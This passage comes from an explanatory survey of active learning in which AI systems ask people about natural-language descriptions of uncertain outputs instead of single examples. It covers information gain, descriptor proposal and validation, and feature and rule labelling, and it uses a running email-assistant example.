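# Asking people in words: natural-language descriptions as queries for human labels on uncertain AI outputs

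## What does it mean to ask about a description instead of an example?

In a description query, an AI system asks a person about a kind of output described in words, without showing a particular one. This is a form of active learning, in which a machine-learning system chooses which questions to ask people during training. Active learning usually aims to save labour, because labels (people's judgements of outputs, such as "acceptable") take time and sometimes an expert's wages, while unlabelled outputs cost almost nothing. For most of the field's history, the standard question was "here is an item, which class does it belong to?" Language models can now write readable descriptions of groups of items, so a system can instead ask, "May the assistant forward messages to people outside the original thread?" One answer might settle a hundred cases, but it might settle some of them wrongly.

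### The active-learning loop

*A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994) describes a loop that has changed little since. A first model is trained on whatever labels exist, then applied to every unlabelled item to score how uncertain it is about each. A person labels the few items with the highest scores, the model is retrained on all the labels so far, and the process repeats for as long as the person is willing to answer. Labelling random items instead works badly when the class of interest is rare. If one text in 1,000 belongs to it, a random sample of 500 will usually contain none.

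The score needs a definition. Lewis and Gale picked the items whose predicted probability lay closest to 0.5. A common measure, as Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models*, is entropy. For a yes-or-no prediction with probability p it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

in bits. A probability of 0.5 gives 1 bit, the maximum. A probability of 0.9 gives 0.47 bits, and 0.99 gives 0.08. With two classes, entropy and closeness to 0.5 put the items in the same order; entropy has the advantage that it extends to three classes or more. It describes the model's present state only. A more elaborate score, expected information gain, estimates how many bits an answer would remove on average.

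Suppose an email assistant proposes 1,000 actions, and an approval model predicts whether the user would accept each one. The prediction is close to 0 or 1 for 800 actions and near the middle for the other 200, so those 200 are the candidates for a question. Of these, 120 match the short phrase "forwards a message to someone outside the original thread". A phrase like this, which is true of some outputs and false of others, is called a descriptor. Its coverage is the share of the uncertain outputs that it matches, which here is 120 out of 200, or 60%.

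### Three questions that look alike

There are at least three ways to ask the user about those forwards.

An example query shows the user a particular message, the thread it came from, and the proposed recipient, and the user says yes or no. With a description query, the user sees no message and answers a question such as "Is it acceptable to forward a message to someone outside the original thread?" A third kind of query, which can be called a worded case, falls between these two. It describes one actual email without showing it, as in "The assistant wants to forward Priya's note about the roof repair to the landlord, who was not on the thread. Is that all right?"

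These questions differ in how many outputs an answer covers and whether the person has seen any of them. A worded case covers a single action, as an example query does, but the user knows only what the account mentions. A description query has the same weakness, and its answer must also hold for 120 different emails. An experiment that compares worded cases with shown ones can measure what is lost by putting a case into words, but not whether a general answer fits the particular emails it covers. Authors often cite work on one kind of question in support of another, and the result may not carry over.

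Description queries have a precursor in active learning. Herde and colleagues, who compared about 60 strategies, divide queries into those about one instance, those that compare instances, and "region queries", which ask about a whole region of the data. A region query typically sets limits on measured features and asks for a proportion, such as the share of items in the positive class among those whose first feature is between 0 and 2 and whose second is at most 10. The person gives one answer for the whole region, whereas in a batch they label each item separately. A descriptor also marks out a region, but in ordinary words, which are easier to read and less exact than numerical limits. For example, readers may disagree about whether a mailing list that includes half the thread counts as "outside the original thread". Region queries also allow for exceptions, because the person can answer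 "about 80%" where a plain yes-or-no question would force a choice.

Who writes the description also matters. In all three questions above, the system chose the subject and the phrasing, and the user could only react. A user who types "never forward anything outside the thread" has chosen both. Lewis and Gale noted that a first classifier could be built from words suggested by a teacher, though they started their experiment from three labelled titles to keep their own preferences out of it. Descriptions written by people and by systems fail in different ways. People write about the situations that occur to them, which may not be the 200 that the approval model is unsure about. The system can target those 200 and still draw the boundary where no user would. Evidence that people write good instructions is therefore weak evidence that they give good answers to machine-worded questions. Some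 methods combine the two approaches. In one that Herde and colleagues list, the system proposes a class and a reason for it, and the person can confirm both or correct either one.

### How answers can agree and still be wrong

Reliability is how closely answers to the same question agree, whether they come from different people or from one person asked twice. Validity is how closely a person's answer matches the judgement they would make after fully inspecting the actual output.

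A reliable answer to a description query can still give some actions the wrong label. Suppose ten colleagues at one firm all answer no to the query about forwarding, and all answer no again a week later. One of the 120 actions forwards a customer's complaint about a late parcel to the courier, who needs the order number to trace it. All ten would approve this action if they opened it, so the label it inherits from their answer is wrong. They probably agreed because they were all thinking of something like a leaked salary discussion.

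Reliability is easier to measure than correctness, since it takes only a second answer, and researchers often use it as a substitute. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, used 2,100 scoring decisions about mathematics conversations between school students and a chatbot at Khan Academy, an online learning organisation. Three expert raters judged whether the student had met each criterion. Their agreement on all seven criteria was at least 0.70 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, and Burleigh treated the majority verdict as ground truth. This is reasonable when the raters can read the whole conversation, although three experts can still make the same mistake. That justification doesn't apply to a description query, because none of the people who agree have seen the output.

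### Why the field began with examples

Before 1994, theorists had studied learning algorithms that invent artificial examples and ask a teacher to label them. Such algorithms can often learn from fewer labels. This seemed hopeless for text because an artificial text, Lewis and Gale wrote, "probably would be uninterpretable by a human teacher". So they had their program choose among texts that people had already written. Their objection was to invented examples, but it applies at least as strongly to descriptions, because a program that cannot compose a news headline cannot compose a question about a class of headlines either.

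Choosing from existing texts worked well. Lewis and Gale used 319,463 Associated Press news titles for training and another 51,991 for testing. They tested ten topics, each covering at most about one title in 200. Each run began with three titles on the topic and went through 249 rounds of four questions, for a total of 999 labels. On the topic of Burma, the resulting classifier scored 0.65 on F1, which combines the share of relevant titles it found with the share of its finds that were relevant. Training on all 319,463 titles gave 0.46. On titles about Dan Quayle, then or recently the US vice-president, the classifier trained on 999 labels did worse than the one trained on all the titles, scoring 0.39 against 0.49. In some cases random sampling needed 500 times as many labels to reach the same score.

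That last figure became the headline result, but it needs two qualifications. Lewis and Gale suspected that their training method made poor use of large samples, which would make the small ones look better by comparison. Also, no human teacher took part. The program took each label from a keyword that the news agency had attached to the story, so an obituary of the ornithologist James Bond counted as a story about bonds. The experiment is good evidence that choosing which cases to ask about helps, but it isn't evidence about how people answer or what form of question suits them.

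Language models have removed the obstacle of 1994. They can write questions that any user can read, and machine-written examples for labelling are practical again for the same reason. They can also check a phrase such as "forwards a message to someone outside the original thread" against each of the 200 uncertain actions, which a word-counting classifier could not do reliably. Without this check, an answer in words would be of little use to the loop, because nothing would connect it to the cases.

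Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, come close to having a model explain its uncertainty in words. They train a language model to judge whether a text is sarcastic, positive or offensive, and to give a label, a rationale and a confidence between 0.5 and 1. One part of the rationale justifies the label, and another names what in the text might divide readers. Training rewards the model for rationales close to a set of reference rationales, and for confidence close to the actual split among human raters. The part about what might divide readers could be used to write a question, but it concerns only one text, whereas a descriptor has to fit many. Also, GPT-4o wrote the reference rationales after being given the majority label and the split. People checked them afterward, but a reason written with the split already known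 may be plausible without being what divided the raters.

### Missing data or real disagreement

A prediction of 0.5 always has an entropy of 1 bit, but it can arise in two ways. The approval model's training data may have included very few forwards, in which case a dozen labels could resolve the uncertainty. Or it may have included hundreds, with cautious colleagues rejecting them and relaxed ones approving, in which case a hundred more labels will only confirm that colleagues disagree.

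The standard loop does not account for the second situation. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) points out that the loop assumes every item has one true label, the person asked supplies that label without error, and all items cost the same to label. Where people differ for good reasons, high entropy may be a property of the task rather than a sign that the model needs more data. A loop that selects high-entropy items then spends its budget on items that labels cannot settle. The paper also separates plausible disagreement from mistakes, which look identical in a column of votes. One remedy it reviews first trains a predictor of human disagreement, then asks about the items where predicted human entropy and model entropy differ most.

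The distinction matters more for description queries. If the model only lacks data, one good answer can be as useful as 120 labels, but if people disagree about forwarding, the system applies one person's opinion to 120 emails.

It would help if the model's uncertainty identified the cases people disagree on, but the evidence that it does is fairly weak. Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025), in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, correlated the average entropy of 29 language models with the entropy of human annotators' votes on whether one sentence follows from another. On one collection of sentence pairs the correlation was 0.28 or 0.39, depending on the group of models; on another it was 0.13 or practically zero. The correlations may be low partly because training on majority labels teaches a model to put all its probability on one answer. In a separate test on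 sentiment, training on the full spread of votes raised the correlation from 0.12 to 0.20 for the larger models and by about 0.01 for the smaller ones.

Image classifiers show a similar pattern. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) reports correlations between model uncertainty and human ambiguity of 0.24 to 0.55 for eight classifiers. On 50.4% of the images in a set of everyday objects and 33.5% in a set of facial expressions, all eight models chose the same class but the human raters were divided. The first percentage overstates the mismatch, because around 50 people rated each object image and a single dissenting vote counted as division. Most of the object images counted this way had little real dispute, and the majority of the models got only 8 of these 5,044 images wrong. The facial expressions are more telling, since each had at most ten raters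 and there was much more disagreement overall.

A different approach is to ask a language model how people would vote. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, had models estimate the share of annotators who would choose each label, and correlated the predicted spread with the real one. The correlations ranged from about 0.36 to 0.46 for hate speech but only from 0.10 to 0.23 for preferences between chatbot answers, which are closer to judgements of whether an AI output is acceptable. Models trained to reason towards checkable answers, as in mathematics, did worse than ordinary chat models where annotators were sharply divided. The models tested date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

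Ni and colleagues also explain why a well-calibrated model can be useless for this purpose. Suppose 60% of annotators choose one label and 40% choose the other. A model that predicts the majority label with 100% confidence is right by the usual standard and has zero calibration error, but its prediction doesn't show that 40% of annotators disagreed.

Burleigh's study found that language models were less confident where expert raters disagreed, but the relationship was no stronger than in the earlier studies. Three small models, all in use in 2026, gave a confidence rating with each scoring decision. Claude Haiku 4.5's average confidence fell from 0.91 on unanimous decisions to 0.83 on split ones, a gap of 1.16 standard deviations. The gaps for the other two were 0.69 and 0.53. These gaps are sizeable, but because only a tenth of the decisions were split, they correspond to correlations of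 roughly 0.16 to 0.33 by the usual conversion. The task was also unusually clear-cut, with written criteria on which the experts mostly agreed.

Targeted training does seem to bring a model's confidence closer to the split in human votes. Lu and colleagues report that their method did this on all three of their tasks without loss of accuracy. But it needs several human votes on every training text, and a loop designed to use few labels will rarely have them.

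The email assistant's 200 uncertain actions are a poor guide to what its users would disagree about. A few more labels would settle some of them. Among the 800 actions on which the approval model is confident, there may be some that half the office would reject. The loop will never select those for a question. A description query can still cover some of them if its descriptor happens to match, whereas an example query about one of the 200 doesn't show the user any of them.

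## How does a system put its uncertainty into a question in words?

Getting from the email assistant's 200 uncertain actions to a question such as "May the assistant forward messages to people outside the thread?" takes five steps:

1. Collect the outputs the system is unsure about, or those on which two models disagree.
2. Have a language model propose descriptors that fit these outputs better than the rest.
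3. Test each descriptor on held-out outputs, meaning ones the language model did not see when it wrote the phrase.
4. Choose the question whose answer should remove the most uncertainty.
5. Turn the answer into labels, or into changed weights in the model.

Researchers developed most of these steps for other purposes, such as comparing two collections of text or finding where image classifiers fail. In most of that work, they did not use the descriptions to ask people questions, so the results are evidence of how well a machine can describe a group of outputs but little evidence of how well people answer.

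### Collecting the uncertain outputs

A system can select its lowest-confidence outputs. *What could go wrong?* (Csurka, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) does this for image models. It sets two confidence thresholds, treats images below the lower one as hard and images above the upper one as easy, and ignores those in between. Because a model can have low confidence for several unrelated reasons, the paper also clusters the hard images and compares each cluster with the most similar easy cluster.

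The question depends heavily on what the system compares the uncertain actions with. If it compares the assistant's uncertain forwards with all 800 settled actions, what distinguishes them is that they are forwards. If it compares them only with forwards that the approval model is sure about, it finds that the uncertain ones go to someone outside the thread, which is a much better subject for a question.

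Asking only when a model's confidence is low misses the cases where it is confident but wrong. Suppose the labelled emails include thirty rejected actions, all of which sent an attachment to someone outside the thread. The user may object to emailing outsiders or to sending attachments, and the labels fit both rules equally well. Ordinary training tends to produce a model that follows whichever rule is easier to learn, and that model can be confident even if the rule is wrong.

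To keep both rules as candidates, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train one neural network with several output heads, which are separate predictors built on shared features. Every head has to predict the labels of the labelled data. To make the heads differ on unlabelled data, training penalises the mutual information between each pair, which measures how well one head's prediction can be guessed from the other's. Rewarding disagreement would not work, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another would disagree everywhere while relying on the same feature. An optional term discourages a head from giving every unlabelled item the same label.

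To choose between the heads, the system then ranks the unlabelled items by how much the heads' predictions differ, asks for labels on the top few, and keeps the head that gets most of them right. In the paper's running example, the labelled photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. One head learns to recognise the animal and another the background, so labelling a single photograph of a cow in the desert can show which head to keep.

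The method works well when the labelled data leave it unclear which feature to use. In one test by Lee and colleagues, every labelled waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. On the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy, two heads trained this way reached 82.4%, against 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two. On data with this kind of complete overlap, the method did better with four labels than two rival methods did with 128. But the unlabelled data must contain cases where the features point to different labels, and the benefit varies. On photographs of celebrities, where the overlap was less complete in one version of the task, accuracy on the worst group was only 55%. The best rival reached 81.1% when its designers could tune it on the worst group's results, and 40.6% when they could not.

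All of these questions are example queries. Someone who labels the cow in the desert settles whether the animal or the background counts, perhaps without realising it. Describing the disagreement would show them what they are deciding. In the email case, the two rules conflict over emails forwarded to an outsider without an attachment, and the system could ask the user about all such emails at once. She could also reply that neither rule is hers and that she objects to salary information leaving the company, which she couldn't explain by labelling one email.

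Lee and colleagues partly solve this problem with heat maps of the image regions that each head relies on, which let a person pick a head without labelling anything new. In a test on images that pair a handwritten digit with a vehicle, one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, and one image was enough to tell them apart. A phrase could also distinguish heads by features that a heat map can't show, such as whether the recipient was already on the thread. Lee and colleagues did not test phrases, so this advantage is an inference.

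### Proposing descriptors

Once the system has a group of uncertain outputs and a group to compare it with, it needs phrases that are true of the first group more often than of the second. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) introduced a method that most later work follows. They gave GPT-3 five texts from each group and had it complete the sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". Five texts is a small sample and some will be untypical, so they first trained a classifier to tell the groups apart and drew some of the samples from the texts it placed most confidently. Repeating this with different samples gave 60 candidate phrases. A second model then checked each phrase on 400 pairs of texts, one from each group, and the system kept the top five.

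They tested this on 54 collections for which people had already written a description of the target class. A mid-sized GPT-3 with no special training and no checking produced a description close to the human one in 7% of cases. Training it for the task and adding the check raised this to 61%, and a larger model reached 76%. The 76% is generous because any of the five phrases could match, and near misses such as "is about sports team" for "is about sports" counted. The larger model produced a phrase with mostly the same meaning for 31 of the 54 collections.

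A phrase can also be true but useless to the person reading it. The uncertain emails may be longer than the others, or sent later in the week, but neither affects whether a user would approve them. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, therefore tell the language model what the person wants to find out. They built pairs of collections with one relevant difference and one distracting one. For instance, two collections might differ in topic, which was the stated goal, and also in language. GPT-4 identified the relevant difference 27% of the time with both the goal and the check, 15% without the goal, and 8% without the check. On real collections, an earlier model's proposals were directly relevant 79% of the time when it had the goal and 52% when it did not. These models date from 2023 or before, so their low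 success rates are weak evidence about current ones. Stating a goal will probably remain useful, because a better model still has to know which differences matter to the user.

Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extended the method to images in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*. Their system, VisDiff, captions 20 images from each set, asks GPT-4 to propose differences based on the captions, and ranks the proposals with CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image. On the hardest pairs of sets, such as people practising yoga and people meditating in the same mountain setting, the top proposal was correct 61% of the time, and at least one of the top five was correct 80% of the time.

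Those sets were clean, but a group of images collected by low confidence includes some that don't belong. Dunlap and colleagues tested the effect of such images by swapping some between the two sets. When they swapped about 30%, the accuracy of the top proposal fell from 63% to 49%, so the method still works on fairly mixed groups, but less accurately. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) uses the same design on road scenes. In it, Qwen3-VL, a freely downloadable model, proposes ten differences at a time from 20 images of each set.

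Other researchers look for the concepts inside a model before putting them into words. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, few of which are active for any one text. *Position* (2025) argues for using these networks to discover unknown concepts. It reports that a method by Movva and colleagues found features that predict a chosen quantity and turned them into phrases, and that raters judged the results more helpful than those of the methods it was compared with. In principle, the chosen quantity could be the approval model's uncertainty, which would avoid splitting the emails into two groups.

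A system can also start with words. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023) feeds written descriptions to an image classifier in place of pictures, using a space in which texts and images have comparable representations. The descriptions on which the classifier does badly indicate which kinds of image it will also do badly on. On the bird photographs, this method identified waterbirds on land and landbirds in water. *Domino* (2022) instead finds groups of errors in existing images and then names them, so it cannot find a problem that its images do not contain. An email assistant that started with words could ask about a situation before it arose, but it might also ask about situations that never arise. *GH-ESD* (2025), by researchers at Apple, reduces that risk by combining a language model's general knowledge with evidence from the images when it proposes a description.

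### Testing a descriptor on held-out outputs

The language model has seen only a few outputs, so its descriptors may fit only those. The usual test is to calculate the share of the uncertain outputs that match a descriptor and subtract the share of the remaining outputs that match it. If "forwards a message to someone outside the original thread" matches 60% of the uncertain actions and 5% of the others, the gap is 55 percentage points. A descriptor that matches both groups equally often has a gap of zero, even if it sounds sensible.

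The test needs fresh outputs, because phrases chosen to fit one sample tend to fit it better than they fit new ones. It also needs a correction for the number of phrases tried. With 60 useless descriptors and a 5% significance threshold, about three will pass by luck. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) show how to do both in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They compare a language model before and after a change such as extra training. A second model proposes a difference based on about 20 pairs of responses. A third model then scores how well responses to prompts not used for the proposal fit the proposed description of the changed or unchanged model, without being told which version wrote them. A standard correction limits the expected share of false findings to 5%.

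*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a less demanding test. A language model checks documents one by one, and a difference counts as valid if the two collections differ by more than 1%. That threshold may be enough for exploring a dataset, but it is far too low for a question to a person, because a question based on a descriptor that barely favours the uncertain group would mostly cover outputs that were never in doubt.

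The measured difference between two groups of texts also depends on who judges them. Zhong and colleagues compared two models trained on different data to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their system compared the texts that only the first model got right with those that only the second got right, and found that one group more often had an informal tone. The language model that checked this finding estimated the gap at 24 percentage points, while crowdworkers who read held-out texts estimated it at 8. Part of the drop may come from the change of sample, because the language model had scored the same half of the data that supplied the proposals. Across the findings that people checked, the two estimates had a rank correlation of 0.71, so a model's score is a reasonable way to order descriptors but a poor guide to the size of the gap.

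Even a descriptor that passes a careful test can miss the real difference. Pope and colleagues gave a model one of 36 personas through hidden instructions and checked whether their method would find it. Nearly every set of prompts yielded a descriptor that passed, but only about 65% yielded one that named the persona, as judged by another language model. The other descriptors typically described a related but vaguer trait and still separated the two versions well, scoring 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For an email assistant, a vague descriptor such as "involves people the user rarely writes to" might pass because it overlaps heavily with "outside the thread". The user would then answer a question about the wrong thing. Zhong and colleagues similarly warn that their system discovers correlations, not causes.

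A larger problem is that a description query needs the outputs it matches to deserve the same label, and this test measures only whether a descriptor picks out the uncertain group. The 55-point gap for outside forwards would be the same whether the user wanted to approve all of them, half of them, or none. Since some of the uncertainty may come from real disagreement, a descriptor can score perfectly and still have low purity, meaning many of the outputs it matches do not deserve the most common label among them.

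Dunlap and colleagues compared pictures that two classifiers both got wrong with pictures they got right, and one of the two top descriptions of the difference was "people interacting with objects". To check it, they used a separate detector to find pictures with people in them. The two classifiers combined were right on 74.9% of those, against 77.3% of pictures without people. The description does point towards a weakness, but it doesn't mean that the classifiers usually fail on pictures of people, since they got about three in four right.

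Csurka and colleagues come closer to what a question needs because they measure two things separately. They test whether the model performs worse on images that match a sentence, and they measure how much of the hard cluster the sentence covers. Neither measurement replaces checking the labels, which requires someone to look at a sample of the emails.

### Choosing the question

Several descriptors may survive the test, and a person will answer only a few questions. Expected information gain gives a way to choose between them. Write θ for what the system wants to know, here which rule the user follows, x for a possible question, and y for the answer. Then

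EIG(x) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y, x)],

where H is entropy in bits and E is the average over the answers the system expects. In words, it is the uncertainty before asking minus the average uncertainty after hearing the answer. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, who trace the formula to the statistician Dennis Lindley's work in 1956, also give an equivalent form:

EIG(x) = H(y | x) − E[H(y | θ, x)].

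This second version starts from how unpredictable the answer is, and subtracts how unpredictable it would remain if the system already knew θ.

The subtraction makes the measure useful. In an example with illustrative figures, Choudhury and colleagues describe a system trying to guess a famous person. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" is very unpredictable, with an entropy of 0.89 bits. But it would be almost as unpredictable, at 0.88 bits, to someone who knew who the person was, so the question is expected to provide only 0.01 bits of information about the person's identity. "Is this person European?" scores 0.97 minus 0.17, or 0.80 bits. Without the subtraction, the two questions would score about the same.

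In the email example, suppose the system assigns equal probability to two rules, that the user objects to outsiders and that she objects to attachments. This is 1 bit of uncertainty. Asking about forwards to an outsider with no attachment helps distinguish the rules, because the first rejects these emails and the second accepts them. An example query shows her one such email. Suppose her answer fails to match her rule 25% of the time, perhaps because she reacts to a rude message. After she answers, the favoured rule has a probability of 0.75 and 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain, so the question removes 0.19 bits. A description query asks about this kind of email in words. If the error rate is 10%, the favoured rule has a probability of 0.90 after she answers and 0.47 bits remain, so the question removes 0.53 bits.

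| What the system asks | Expected information gain |
|---|---|
| One example query, 25% error | 0.19 bits |
| Four example queries, 25% error each, independent | 0.54 bits |
| One description query, 10% error | 0.53 bits |
| The same, if a third of people reply "it depends" | 0.35 bits |
| The same, if 64% reply "it depends" | 0.19 bits |

On these figures, a description query gives about as much information as four example queries. But the figures are invented, and swapping the two error rates would swap the results. The last two rows show another weakness. If people are equally likely to say "it depends" under either rule, that reply carries no information, and the gain shrinks in proportion to how often they say it. The description query loses its advantage over a single example query once about 64% of people give that reply. In practice, "it depends" usually does carry information, because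 it suggests that the descriptor is too broad, but a system that considers only two rules cannot record that.

The calculation assumes that one rule holds for everything the descriptor matches, so it counts any exception as an error. When a user who generally objects to outsiders approves the forward to the courier, the calculation treats her answer as noise, although it is the correct label for that email. If the 25% "error" in the example queries consists of such exceptions, the description query is still better at identifying the rule, but that rule gives the wrong label to a quarter of the emails.

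A score in bits also doesn't reflect how many outputs a descriptor matches. A descriptor that matches three emails scores the same as one that matches seventy if both distinguish between the same two rules. If the aim is to get labels, the system also has to weigh coverage.

In practice the system has far more than two possibilities to consider. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) points out that the true gain depends on a probability distribution that nobody can observe, so any system has to work from an estimate. Choudhury and colleagues build their estimate by having a language model list possible values of θ, discarding those that conflict with earlier answers, and treating the rest as equally likely. The model then proposes questions, and the system calculates the expected gain of each. The discarding was necessary because even GPT-4o often suggested possibilities that earlier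 answers had ruled out, and it became too confident too soon.

Choosing questions this way seems to help. In games of 20 Questions, it raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with telling the model to ask good questions. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) applies the same principle to a shopping assistant that tries to find the product a customer wants. It also reports that the assistant asked more informative questions and was more likely to find the product. OPEN, a system for learning preferences, uses the same calculation.

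These tasks are easier than judging acceptability in one important respect. They have a definite answer, a person or a product, that doesn't change from one case to the next, whereas an approval rule has exceptions. It is also unclear whether a model can learn the skill in one setting and use it in another. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains language models to imitate a program that selects questions by expected information gain, and finds no comparable transfer to tasks left out of training.

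### Turning the answer into labels or weights

Suppose the user says that forwards to an outsider are fine if nothing is attached, and 70 of the uncertain actions fit this description. The most direct way to use her answer is to turn it into a labelling rule (a "labeling function" in the literature), which gives the same label to every output that meets a condition. Here, the rule labels all 70 actions "acceptable". *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances* (2024) collects people's feedback on both rules and single items, and uses the rules to label data automatically. Because such rules make mistakes, cover only part of the data and sometimes contradict each other, the training procedure estimates how much weight to give each one.

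The mistakes differ from those in ordinary labels. If the user labelled the 70 emails one at a time with a 10% error rate, about seven labels would be wrong, scattered among the rest. If she answers one question with a 10% error rate, there is a 90% chance that none of the labels is wrong and a 10% chance that all of them are, assuming again that one rule covers all the emails. The average number of errors is the same, but a model can often learn the right rule despite seven scattered errors, whereas it will learn the wrong rule from 70 identical ones. Marking each email as 90% likely to be acceptable doesn't solve this if the training procedure treats the 70 labels as independent evidence, because they all come from one answer.

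The system can instead change the model's weights without labelling anything. With two heads, it could give less weight to the head that rejects outsiders and more to the head that rejects attachments. Clarify, in which people write the descriptions themselves, changes how much particular training examples count. Such adjustments can affect outputs well beyond those the question covered. The head that rejects attachments, for example, also rejects those sent to people who were on the thread all along, which the user was never asked about. A labelling rule, by contrast, applies only to outputs that match its condition.

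### A system that joins most of the steps

*Co-DETECT* (2025) comes closest to the full process. It helps researchers write a codebook, the instructions annotators follow when labeling texts. The researcher supplies a draft and 500 to 1,000 texts. GPT-4.1 labels every text and gives a confidence score. When its confidence is low, it writes a rule for the case in the form "when this happens, do that". The system groups similar cases, 10 to 20 at a time, and a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, writes a more general rule for each group and merges overlapping rules. The researcher accepts, edits or ignores the suggestions, and GPT-4.1 labels all the texts again with the enlarged codebook.

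The system skips two of the steps. It doesn't test its descriptions on held-out texts before showing them, and it leaves the researcher to choose which ones to consider. It also proposes an answer with each description. This saves effort, but a person who sees "treat sarcastic insults as hate speech" may agree more readily than someone asked how to treat such insults.

The descriptions were mostly accurate. Three users drew 41 texts from the groups and judged that the suggested description fitted 33 of them (80%), often in under five seconds each. The reasoning model wrote the descriptions from those same groups, so this test doesn't measure how well they fit new texts or how many texts outside the groups they also match. If one text in five doesn't fit its own group's description, a rule applied to the whole group will mislabel some of those texts. In a wider survey of ten users, five of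 them co-authors of the paper, nine thought the system could help them discover cases they had not known about, and four worried that it would overlook some.

The enlarged codebooks also improved GPT-4.1's own labelling. Its F1 score rose from 0.21 to 0.25 on hate speech, from 0.28 to 0.30 on negative emotions, and from 0.03 to 0.33 on positive emotions. The last gain was so large mainly because the original codebook had led the model to miss almost every positive text. All three scores remained low. The comparison changed only the codebook, so it doesn't show whether the researcher would have done better by spending the same 45 minutes labelling examples.

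## Do people train better models by judging features and rules than by labelling examples?

For text, the answer is usually yes, but the evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest. Most of the comparisons predate language models that can write readable descriptions, so people judged something simpler, such as a single word or a rule that labels every text containing it. The largest comparisons replaced people with a simulated labeller, a program that looks up the answer in data people labelled earlier. The program can calculate exactly how often a rule is right, while a person has to estimate it. These simulations can therefore measure how much a good answer improves a model, but they assume that people can give one.

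### Labelling words

A feature is any property of an item that a model can use, such as whether an email contains the word "invoice". In 2006, Raghavan, Madani and Jones proposed that active learning should ask people about features as well as whole items. A year later, Raghavan and Allan's Tandem Learning alternated between the two, asking for labels on texts and then on words. In 2009, Druck, Settles and McCallum's *Active Learning by Labeling Features* asked only about words.

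One task was to divide apartment advertisements into 11 fields, such as rent, neighbourhood and contact details. The program shows the user a word, such as "call", and the user replies with a label, such as "contact". This reply means that the word is a good sign of contact details, even if it sometimes appears elsewhere. A word can have two labels, as with "included", which may point to utilities or to other features of the apartment. The user skips any word that has no clear label.

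The user has not labelled any advertisement, so the program needs another way to learn from the reply. It turns the reply into a constraint on the model's average prediction:

1. Find every place where "call" occurs in the unlabelled advertisements.
2. Average the model's predictions for those places, which gives one probability for each field.
3. Compare this average with a target. If the user named one field, its target is 1. If she named two, each has a target of 0.5.
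4. Adjust the model to bring the average closer to the target.

When the user names one field, the penalty is −log₂ p bits, where p is the average probability of that field. The adjustment also affects what the model learns about other words. If "call" often occurs near "appointment", the model starts to treat "appointment" as a sign of contact details too.

Because the constraint applies to an average, it leaves some room for exceptions. Suppose "call" occurs ten times. The model gives "contact" a probability of 0.99 in nine places and 0.01 in the tenth, where the advertisement mentions a call box at the gate. The average is 0.892 and the penalty is 0.16 bits. A labelling rule would label all ten places "contact", and the average penalty would be 0.68 bits, nearly all of it from the call box. An email assistant could use a user's answer about outside forwards as a constraint on an average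 too, which would push the model less strongly to reject the message to the courier. But the target is still 1, so the constraint reduces the penalty for exceptions without helping the model find them.

Druck and colleagues considered choosing words by expected information gain, but this would have required retraining the model for every possible answer to every question. They instead used a score that takes less computation and favours words that occur where the model is uncertain, with a modest bonus for common words.

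To compare labelling words with labelling examples for equal effort, the researchers timed people doing both. Labelling a word took 4 seconds on average, skipping one took 2 seconds, and marking one token (a word or punctuation mark) in an advertisement took 0.7 seconds. A simulated labeller then worked at these speeds for ten minutes. The model trained on words put 74.6% of tokens in the right field, against 57.9% for the best method that used labelled advertisements. On a second task, dividing bibliographic references into fields such as author and book title, the model trained on words scored 88.1%, against 83.2%. Part of the gain came from choosing the words well, since randomly chosen words gave 64.8% on the first task and 83.7% on the second.

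The simulated labeller worked from the true label of every occurrence, so it never misjudged a word. Three real users then spent ten minutes on each method, and all three trained a better model by labelling words. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only three people, and the training method changed along with the question. The users also saw each word in several real contexts, together with the model's current prediction, so they had more information than a description alone would give. In 2011, Settles's DUALIST again asked about words and texts together.

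### Judging rules that a system proposes

A labelled word can also become a rule, such as "if a review contains 'terrible', label it negative". People who write such rules from scratch tend to run out of ideas after the first few. Boecking, Neiswanger and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Weak Supervision*, give the example of online discussion posts about atheism. The name "Salman Rushdie" is a useful clue to the topic, but few people would think of it before seeing a post that mentions him. Their system therefore proposes the rules and asks an expert to judge them:

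1. Generate candidate rules. For reviews, the system takes every word that is neither very rare nor very common and pairs it with each possible label.
2. Show the expert one rule and ask whether it would be right more often than chance. The expert can answer yes, no or "I don't know".
3. Model the answers. Fifty small neural networks predict what the expert would say about each remaining rule, based on which texts the rule labels and how.
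4. Choose the next rule. One version asks about rules whose accuracy is uncertain and probably near 70%. Another asks about the rule that the expert is most likely to accept.
5. Combine the rules. A statistical model estimates how far to trust each rule from the pattern of agreement among them, then gives every text a probability for each label. A classifier trains on those probabilities.

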